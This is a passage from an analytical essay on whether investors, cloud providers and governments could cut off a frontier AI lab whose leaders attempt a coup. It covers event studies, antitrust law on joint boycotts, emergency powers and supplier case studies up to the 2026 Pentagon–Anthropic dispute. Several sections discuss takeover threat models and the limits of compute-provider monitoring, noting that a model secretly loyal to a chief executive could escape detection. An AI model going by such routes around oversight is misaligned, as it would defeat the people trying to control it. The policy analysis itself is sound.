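South Africa also depended on new money. In 1985 more than half of its foreign debt was due within a year. That summer the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans, and other banks followed. Within weeks the government had closed the stock exchange and suspended most repayments of foreign debt. The banks acted mainly because they were afraid of losing their money, like the depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank run, but their withdrawal hurt the government far more than the sale of shares had.

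Frontier labs have had little trouble raising money so far. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Its share offering in November, the largest in history, valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Any investor who refused to invest in February would have missed a roughly fourfold rise in nine months.

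### A protest on the day of the share offering

Critics of Anthropic chose 18 November, the day the company priced its shares, to publish the MisAnthropic Statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed it along with scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also accuses the company of trying to "consolidate power". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

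Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, but that evening it announced a price of $83 for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and by mid-afternoon were about 14% above it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November, and Anthropic's proceeds imply that the underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, had also bought all 147 million extra shares covered by their option.

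The statement may still have put off some investors, and the price might have been higher without it, but nobody can measure that effect. Most large investors had probably placed their orders before the statement appeared. Its main complaints were also familiar by then. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that was already losing allies in the AI safety movement.

But the offering makes it hard to believe that general warnings about a lab's power will deprive it of money. An investor could agree with the whole statement and still expect the shares to rise. Some may even have bought shares because they thought Anthropic could gain power over the economy.

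### What share prices can show about an attempted seizure of power

Researchers often measure the effect of bad news on a company with an event study, which compares its share price with what they would have expected without the news. King's 2011 paper estimates how each boycotted company's shares had moved with the market over the previous 239 trading days. It then calculates

abnormal return = R − (α + β × R<sub>m</sub>)

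where R is the share's return on the day, R<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, α (alpha) is the share's usual daily return when the market does not move, and β (beta) is how strongly it follows the market. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 1%. The share should fall by 1.2%, so if it falls by 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the next day, and left out cases with other important news, such as an earnings report.

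On average, the targets' shares fell by 0.43% more than expected. With about 177 targets and a standard deviation of 3.62%, a drop that small could be due to chance. Continued coverage seems to matter more. A target's shares fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

For a single company, a two-day fall of less than about 7% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. At Anthropic's offer price, 7% is about $105 billion. King's method could not test the November statement, because Anthropic's shares had never traded before and will not have 239 days of prices until late 2027. Nobody could apply the method to the ChatGPT boycott either, because OpenAI has no listed shares.

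An event study also needs a date when investors were surprised. An open attempt to seize power would provide one, but a lab that moved slowly and denied everything would not. Its share price might fall a little after each rumour and recover after each denial.

None of the conduct in the boycott studies was nearly as grave as an attempted coup. Graver conduct should drive away more customers, as the study of the factory closures suggests, and businesses might leave just because they feared prosecution. But these studies cannot be used to estimate how many more would leave, because that would require extrapolating from offensive advertisements to the overthrow of a government.

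Even a clear fall in the share price could mean either that investors expected partners to leave the lab or that they expected the government to take it over while its partners stayed. If investors thought the leaders would win and reward their shareholders, the price might rise.

Investors have reacted that way to coups before. Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu studied companies that had lost property to foreign governments which the United States then secretly tried to overthrow, in countries including Iran, Guatemala and Chile. When American officials secretly approved a coup, the shares of a company that had lost all its property in the country rose by about 9% more than expected over four days. The public didn't know about the plans yet, so people with inside information were probably buying. These companies hoped to recover their property, a motive that a rogue lab's shareholders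 would not have. But the buyers evidently saw a planned coup as a chance to make money, and some of the lab's investors might too.

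## Law on joint refusals to deal and on government orders to cut a firm off

Even if a lab's partners want to leave and trust one another to do it, they may break the law by agreeing to leave together. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors much more strictly than a company's own decision. But the government has powers that might let it order all suppliers to cut off the lab at the same time, in which case they would need no agreement.

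### What a company may do alone

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. The main exception is a refusal meant to create or maintain a monopoly. Amazon could therefore publish a policy of dropping any lab that defied a court, and carry it out as far as its contracts allowed.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. An article in Lawfare explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A group boycott, in which firms agree not to deal with a particular firm, can fall under either rule.

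Companies can form an illegal agreement without signing anything, but the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that acting alike does not by itself prove one. If Amazon's exit from a lab made leaving worthwhile for Google, Google could probably leave the next day without breaking antitrust law. It might break the law if the two companies' chief executives had agreed by phone beforehand that both would leave.

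The victim of an illegal boycott can recover three times its losses, and a court can make any one participant pay the full amount, with no right to reclaim a share from the others. If a boycott cost a lab $20 billion and the accusation against the lab turned out to be false, Google could owe $60 billion. Even a 5% chance of losing such a case would add $3 billion to Google's expected cost of leaving. In the earlier four-supplier example without backfilling, that would raise its break-even chance of being pivotal from 36.4% to 39.4%. Google's chance of being pivotal was 37.5% if each rival was as likely to leave as to stay, so the legal risk alone would change its decision from leaving to staying.

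### Boycotts that reached the Supreme Court

In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that a boycott can be illegal even if its victim is too small to matter to the market. Klor's, a small appliance shop in San Francisco next door to a Broadway-Hale department store, accused the chain of conspiring with ten national manufacturers and their distributors to deny it goods or sell to it only on worse terms. The defendants replied that hundreds of other shops nearby sold the same appliances, but the Court ruled that this was no defence.

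Google competes with Anthropic much as Broadway-Hale competed with Klor's. So if Google persuaded Amazon and Microsoft to stop supplying Anthropic, it could not defend itself by arguing that customers still had plenty of other AI models.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) narrowed the per se rule. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing, and the member lost the cooperative's low prices. The Court held that the rule of reason applied unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. The Court said that the boycotts it had condemned outright generally had no plausible efficiency justification and involved firms, often dominant ones, cutting competitors off from necessary supplies or customers.

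This would help a group of small suppliers more than it would help Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control much of the compute a lab needs and also sell AI models. These three companies could reply that they wanted to stop a crime, not weaken a competitor. A court might then apply the rule of reason, but it might still give little weight to safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. According to one antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from trading competition for safety.

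In the older case of *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and they argued that the copying was unlawful. The Court held that even if it was, private companies were not entitled to combine against it. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a lab for breaking the law would also have to explain why their case was different.

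In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. They argued that better pay would give defendants better lawyers. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court accepted that the cause might be worthwhile but found the boycott illegal per se, because the lawyers were competitors who had combined to raise their own fees.

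The Court reached a different result in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began to boycott white merchants to support demands for racial equality. A state court ordered the boycotters to pay $1.25 million for the merchants' losses. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent boycott and that only those responsible for violence could be liable for the harm it caused.

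People who cancel subscriptions to protest against a rogue lab resemble the residents of Claiborne County, so they face little legal risk. Cloud providers fall somewhere between the residents and the lawyers. They would be defending constitutional government, but Google would also gain some of Anthropic's customers. If Google shared that gain with Amazon, Amazon might be more willing to leave, but the boycott would look more like a cartel.

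### The advertisers who left X

Many advertisers cut their spending on Twitter, now X, after Musk bought it. In August 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, and several large companies, accusing them of organising a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an initiative that set standards for the content advertisers wished to avoid. Two days later, the federation closed the initiative. It denied wrongdoing but said the allegations had drained the initiative's resources.

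On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* reports that X cannot amend and refile its claims against most of the defendants. One of the judge's reasons was that X had not alleged the advertisers meant to help one of its rivals.

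X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that a boycott's target can suffer antitrust injury even when none of its competitors took part. Yun cites *Trial Lawyers*, where the boycott directly harmed the boycotters' trading partner. If the Fifth Circuit agrees with Yun, a lab's business customers will have more reason to avoid a joint boycott. If it upholds the dismissal, those customers will face less legal risk, but Google and Microsoft will benefit little, because a lab could plausibly allege that they boycotted it to help their own AI businesses.

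The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, took up the same issue in a merger. In June 2025 it agreed to let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion, on the condition that Omnicom not coordinate with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Omnicom may still follow an individual client's instructions.

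These disputes probably make companies warier of acting together. The advertisers won the first stage of their case, but it took more than 19 months, and the initiative that had brought them together shut down within days of the lawsuit. Insurers had also left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, whose members had promised to cut the emissions linked to their policies. The reinsurer Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and many others followed after 23 state attorneys general questioned whether the alliance was legal. Texas and other states also sued the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production, and a judge let most of the case proceed.

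Political pressure may have driven some of these companies away as much as legal risk did, and none of them faced anything like a coup. But a lab accused of preparing a coup would surely call the accusation political, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which often need regulators to approve acquisitions, would remember what happened to Omnicom.

### Proposals to protect cooperation on AI safety

In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, and the FTC told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead. The agencies have since invited comments on possible new guidelines, and the FTC asked whether "conditional dealing with competitors" needs more explanation.

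On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, and Altman said there was no need to wait for a waiver. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, arguing that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit may well fail, but it shows that customers, as well as the lab being cut off, might sue over a joint withdrawal, and that making the statements publicly does not prevent a claim of conspiracy.

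The Trump administration has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of big technology companies also objected, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

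Congress has been more receptive. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill while it was still under negotiation, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would protect two kinds of cooperation:

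- exchanging information or assistance about listed AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or otherwise limit the development, training, use or release of AI in order to reduce those risks, after written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division

The bill applies to "non-Federal entities", which include private companies such as cloud providers. It is less clear whether providers could use it to cut off a lab. The bill's protection for exchanging information does not permit boycotting, but there is no such exclusion for agreements to limit AI, and refusing a lab the computers it needs would limit its training. However, the listed risks do not expressly include a lab's leaders seizing power. The closest is AI that substantially reduces the ability of a government or an auditor to oversee it or shut it down, which might describe a model with a hidden loyalty.

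The companies would also have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action served any other purpose. Google would find that hard to prove if it expected Anthropic's customers to move to Gemini. Even then, a court could stop the companies if the government showed that their action would probably increase the listed risks overall. The bill changes only antitrust law, so Anthropic could still sue a supplier for breach of contract.

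Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a special exemption in November, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or review particular plans on request. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* replies that such reviews often take months, and that federal guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or prevent claims under state law. People who contributed to the bill wrote the article, so it is hardly neutral, but the September lawsuit supports its point about private plaintiffs.

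European law would also make a joint withdrawal risky. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it brings economic benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies may ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new questions, though it can decline to give any.

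### How the government could order a cut-off

A government order to cut off a lab would change every supplier's incentives at once. No supplier could lawfully take over business that another had given up, the penalty for continuing to serve the lab could exceed any profit, and suppliers that complied would have a strong defence against claims that they had broken a contract or conspired. Each would also know that the others had received the same order. Companies that cannot legally agree on a boycott can still ask for such an order together, because the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to lobby the government jointly.

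No American statute plainly authorizes the government to order a rogue AI lab's partners to cut it off, though several come close. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the president may act only on property in which a foreigner has an interest. A threat from an American chief executive in California would not obviously meet the first condition, though a lab with foreign shareholders might meet the second.

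Export controls can work quickly. In June 2026 the government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models. Anthropic restricted access on 12 June, days after Fable's general release. According to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026), the order reportedly followed an intervention by Amazon. If so, Amazon found it easier to go to the government than to withhold anything itself.

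Those controls lasted 18 days, according to Just Security. They cut off foreign customers but left Anthropic's computers in the United States running. Export controls could also keep a lab from using chips abroad or sharing controlled technology with foreign employees, but they would not normally stop Amazon from renting the lab a data centre in Indiana.

The Defense Production Act reaches further into the domestic economy. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence orders first. A president could try to use the allocation power to assign a lab's rented chips to somebody else. Companies that comply with an order under the Act are protected from claims for damages. Nobody has used the Act to shut down an AI lab, and a court might find that doing so exceeded the statute. Congress must also renew these powers periodically.

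Section 708 of the Act also lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, which gives them a defence to antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar agreement could let cloud providers decide in advance, with officials present, how they would cut off a lab.

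A court injunction would probably work best against a purely domestic attempt. The Justice Department or a state could ask a judge to stop the lab's leaders from carrying out an unlawful plan, and the judge could issue a temporary order within hours. A federal injunction also binds anyone who knows of it and actively helps the defendant violate it. If a judge had ordered a lab to stop training a model, a cloud provider that knowingly supplied more chips for the training could be in contempt. The government would need a sound legal claim and enough evidence, which it might not have until late.

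A government order to cut off a lab has little effect on suppliers outside the country. No supplier can switch off the machines at data centres the lab controls itself, so someone would have to enforce the order there.

### Making compute providers part of the system

The government would also have to know when to act. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legal duties for compute providers that would help the government find out. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers' use, verify who those customers are and what kind of work they run, and restrict access for those that break the rules. Banks do something similar when they check customers' identities and block suspicious payments, as do airlines when they refuse to let a passenger board.

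Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this with billing records and basic technical data that they already collect. From these, a provider could tell roughly how much compute a customer had used and whether it was training a large model or running a finished one. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the model was trained on or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. A provider might therefore notice a huge training run that a lab had not declared, but would miss that a declared model was secretly loyal to the chief executive.

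The proposal has a clear advantage over a pledge as a remedy for the collective action problem. If the law required every provider to cut off a lab that ran an unlicensed model, no provider would have to wonder whether its rivals would do the same. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to companies that run their own data centres, so a lab could not avoid them by leaving the cloud. They warn that a lab could still move to a country with looser rules unless other governments joined.

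The proposal built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A duty to report would also conflict with the financial interests of a provider that owned a large share of the lab, so the rules would need penalties for failing to report.

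### Whether antitrust risk matters in an emergency

If a lab were obviously attempting a coup, antitrust law would probably not deter anyone from cutting it off. It is hard to imagine Google's lawyers keeping the lab running because they feared an antitrust suit. The damages would be small compared with the loss of the company, and American juries would be reluctant to award them to the plotters.

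The law matters more beforehand, when the facts are in dispute and partners have the most leverage. Just Security reports that Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Chinese companies were doing this to several members at once, which gave those members a shared reason to cooperate. Planning to cut off an American lab would be even more delicate, and the forum would be a strange place to do it, since Anthropic and OpenAI are members along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

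Another Lawfare article points out that fear of enforcement can stop cautious companies from cooperating even where the law would allow it. But companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse to avoid talks they never wanted. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

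Partners could do much of their preparation separately. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, advise labs to decide in advance what would make them restrict a dangerous model, who would make the decision and which customers would need a substitute, and to write the right to restrict it into their contracts. A cloud provider could prepare in the same way to cut off a dangerous lab. If Amazon published its conditions for leaving, Google and Microsoft could read them and independently publish their own.

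The partners could not safely promise one another to leave, which matters because talking let groups of four act together in the pricing experiments. Published policies would partly replace such talks, particularly if they all depended on an event everyone could see, such as a court ruling. Antitrust law therefore looks like an obstacle to a joint withdrawal, but a smaller one than the profits a supplier would give up.

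### When the government sides with the lab

A president who was part of the attempt, or expected to benefit from it, would not use these powers to cut the lab off, and could use the same statutes to prevent a cut-off. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies supply something than to making them stop. If Amazon tried to leave, the president could try to use the Act to order it to keep serving the lab as a matter of national defence.

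The Justice Department could also investigate the suppliers for an illegal boycott. If the Schiff–Banks bill were law, the suppliers would have to give the department written notice before acting, and officials friendly to the lab could then warn it. A government may also use its powers to cut off a lab that has not gone rogue, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

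Suppliers would then have to turn to the courts and the states. A judge could block an unlawful federal order, though perhaps not before the lab had used the time it gained. States can shield private companies from federal antitrust law if they clearly authorise the conduct and actively supervise it, so California could in theory pass a law authorising and supervising a joint cutoff by cloud providers. Courts read this immunity narrowly. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First-Quarter Update* (2026) describes a March decision in which the Fifth Circuit denied it to a Texas city because state law had not clearly authorised cities to act anticompetitively. A valid federal order would also override any conflicting state law.

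## Cases in which technology suppliers were pressed to drop a customer

Technology companies, including some that now supply frontier labs, have several times been pressed to drop a customer. Nobody accused these customers of trying to take over a country, but their cases are the closest available evidence on whether such suppliers leave together, who replaces them and how long the customer goes without service.

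### WikiLeaks in 2010

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks began releasing secret American diplomatic cables. Attackers flooded its website with traffic, so it moved to servers rented from Amazon. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about hosting the site, and Amazon removed it on 1 December. Amazon said it was enforcing its terms of service and denied acting at the government's request.

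EveryDNS, which connected the site's name to its servers, dropped WikiLeaks the next day. PayPal then stopped handling donations to the site, and MasterCard and Visa had done the same by 7 December, all four companies acting without a court order.

WikiLeaks was back online within hours, on European servers and under a Swiss web address, and within two weeks supporters had set up more than a thousand copies of the site. The lost donations were much harder to replace. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said the loss of payment services had cost it 95% of its revenue, and suspended publishing to raise funds. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that one payment company had broken its contract by cutting off the firm that collected WikiLeaks' donations, but by then the donations had been blocked for most of two years.

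Thousands of companies could host a website, while two networks handled most card payments. Compute on the scale a frontier lab needs is more like card payments, because few companies can supply it.

### Parler in 2021

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, some of whom had used it to call for violence before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Members of Congress and a group of Amazon employees urged technology companies to drop it. Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January, and Apple followed on 9 January. Amazon, which hosted the whole service, gave it about a day's notice and switched it off at the end of 10 January. Parler's chief executive said that its email providers, text-message providers and lawyers also left.

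No large cloud provider took Parler on as a customer. The site was down for five weeks, until a small hosting company called SkySilk brought it back online on 15 February 2021. The iPhone app returned that May, but Google did not readmit Parler to its store until September 2022.

Parler sued Amazon, claiming that Amazon had conspired with Twitter and had been required to give 30 days' notice. In an early ruling on 21 January, a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service and found very little evidence of a conspiracy. Three rivals had dropped Parler within three days without any known agreement. They had all seen the same attack on television, and they knew that their customers and staff had seen it too.

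Leaving was also cheap. Parler was a tiny customer for Amazon, whereas Anthropic is one of its largest.

### When only one supplier left

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. No other supplier followed. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over part of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft had subcontracts. The programme continued. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

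In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's work for the Israeli military for months, and after the report, a few of them occupied its president's office. On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, but it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

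The *Guardian*'s sources said that the unit had already moved the data out, within days of the August report, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. If they are right, the unit lost little or no service, because Microsoft took seven weeks to investigate and another provider was available. A lab could not move large-scale training so easily, but it could use a similar delay to sign contracts with other providers.

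In both cases the pressure came mainly from each company's own staff. That gave Google and Microsoft a reason to withdraw, but it did not make their rivals' staff or customers angry at the same time.

### OpenAI in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, Microsoft was the lab's only cloud provider and its largest investor. Microsoft heard about the dismissal just before the public did. Over the weekend, it and other investors, including Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take him back. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some investors considered suing.

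On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join it to run a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to Altman's return.

OpenAI's customers kept their service throughout, although The Information reported that more than 100 of them had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Rivals were evidently ready to take OpenAI's business, and customers were ready to talk to them, before anyone outside the board knew what Altman was supposed to have done.

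Microsoft, an indispensable supplier to OpenAI, got what it wanted in four days without cutting off the company's computing. It already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so if it had also hired the staff, it could have continued most of the research itself and left the board with little more than the company's name. But Microsoft used this power to restore a chief executive it trusted, at a company in which it had invested billions, against directors who had given almost no public evidence for their decision.

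The method also depended on the lab having human staff to hire away. A supplier could not empty a rogue lab by offering its researchers jobs if the lab had replaced most of them with AI systems, as in Forethought's scenarios.

### The order to cut off Anthropic

In 2026 the American government ordered a large group of companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, a frontier lab. The dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

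The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon keep a vendor out of sensitive systems to prevent sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat as essential a product that the first threat treated as dangerous.

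Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth wrote that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Hegseth's order, read literally, required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic that evening. Anthropic had not yet signed its contracts with SpaceXAI, so it would probably have had to shut down if all three had complied. The order worked like a secondary sanction, since each company had to choose between the Pentagon's business and Anthropic's.

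None of the three is known to have stopped. They had good reason to doubt that Hegseth meant what he had written, because he said in the same post that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Anthropic did that partly through other companies' clouds. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. It kept Anthropic's products out of purchases for national security systems and did not mention a general ban on trade.

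Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. But Anthropic had only refused two contract terms, publicly, while offering to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The case therefore shows how partners respond when a powerful accuser tells them to leave and many of them doubt both the accusation and the order. It cannot show what they would do if they believed a lab was planning a coup.

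### The cloud providers stayed

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said separately that customers could keep using Claude outside defence work. Microsoft did so first, on Thursday 5 March, followed by Google on Friday and then Amazon, according to heise's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* adds that the reassurances came from spokespeople and that none of the three had issued a public statement. Amazon even kept Claude on GovCloud, its service for government customers.

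Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the rule and found that it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Google and Amazon then ran less risk in taking the same position, because the Pentagon would have had to punish all three of its largest cloud suppliers. Microsoft's position may have made it easier for the other two to stay, though all three might have reached the same view anyway. If one supplier had left first, that could also have made it easier for the others to leave.

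The cloud providers' financial interests were in line with the legal advice. heise notes that they stood to lose heavily if customers switched platforms, and Amazon and Google also owned large stakes in Anthropic. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each reason counted. Microsoft's case is the most informative of the three, because its stake in OpenAI made it look like the large supplier most willing to leave Anthropic, yet it was the first to say it would stay. It may have had more to fear from a government that could tell it which AI models to sell.

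Over the next two months suppliers did more business with Anthropic. Amazon increased its investment in April. In May SpaceX, a large military contractor, agreed to rent computers to Anthropic. Hegseth had forbidden contractors to deal with the lab, but by then a judge had suspended his order.

Rivals also acted together on Anthropic's behalf. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that four technology trade associations, whose members include Amazon and Google, asked the federal appeals court in Washington in March for permission to support Anthropic. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a further joint brief in April. A group of investors and some employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs on Anthropic's side. Supporting Anthropic in court carried far less legal risk than a joint boycott, and the rivals shared an interest in doing so because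 the government could apply the same label to any of them.

### Agencies and contractors left

The companies and agencies that depended most on the government behaved differently. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and others took similar steps over the following days. The agencies had a direct order from the president and little to lose by leaving.

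*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, said it would follow the government's direction. The company said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models. Other contractors told their staff to switch to alternatives such as OpenAI.

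Some companies went further than the formal label required. One of Anthropic's partners moved a non-military contract, with the Food and Drug Administration, to a competing model. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how they might be affected. Turkish banks had been just as cautious about Russian payments.

Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These estimates are probably on the high side, because Anthropic wanted the court to take the threat seriously. Its service never went down, and in the first week of March more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, partly because of the same dispute that had set off the boycott of ChatGPT.

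### How quickly rivals replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman later admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Here Anthropic, the supplier, refused a customer's terms, and its rival OpenAI took its place. The two labs apparently wanted similar limits. Each could have strengthened the other's position by holding out, but OpenAI had a large contract to gain and no assurance that Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would refuse it. All of them already worked with the military, as *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes from records obtained through a lawsuit.

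Signing the agreement took hours, but moving the work took about seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of technology, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems.

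The Pentagon still had AI in the meantime, and reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran after announcing the ban. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar's company sells the Pentagon the system in which Claude had been running, and Michael wrote the memo that justified the label, so neither was likely to report serious problems.

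That system, Maven Smart System, grew out of the programme Google left in 2018. It has lost two leading AI suppliers in eight years and carried on both times. The court found that Anthropic, the second supplier, cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, so it could not have stopped Maven quickly. A cloud provider has more power over a lab than a lab has over such a customer, because the provider controls the machines.

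### What the courts decided

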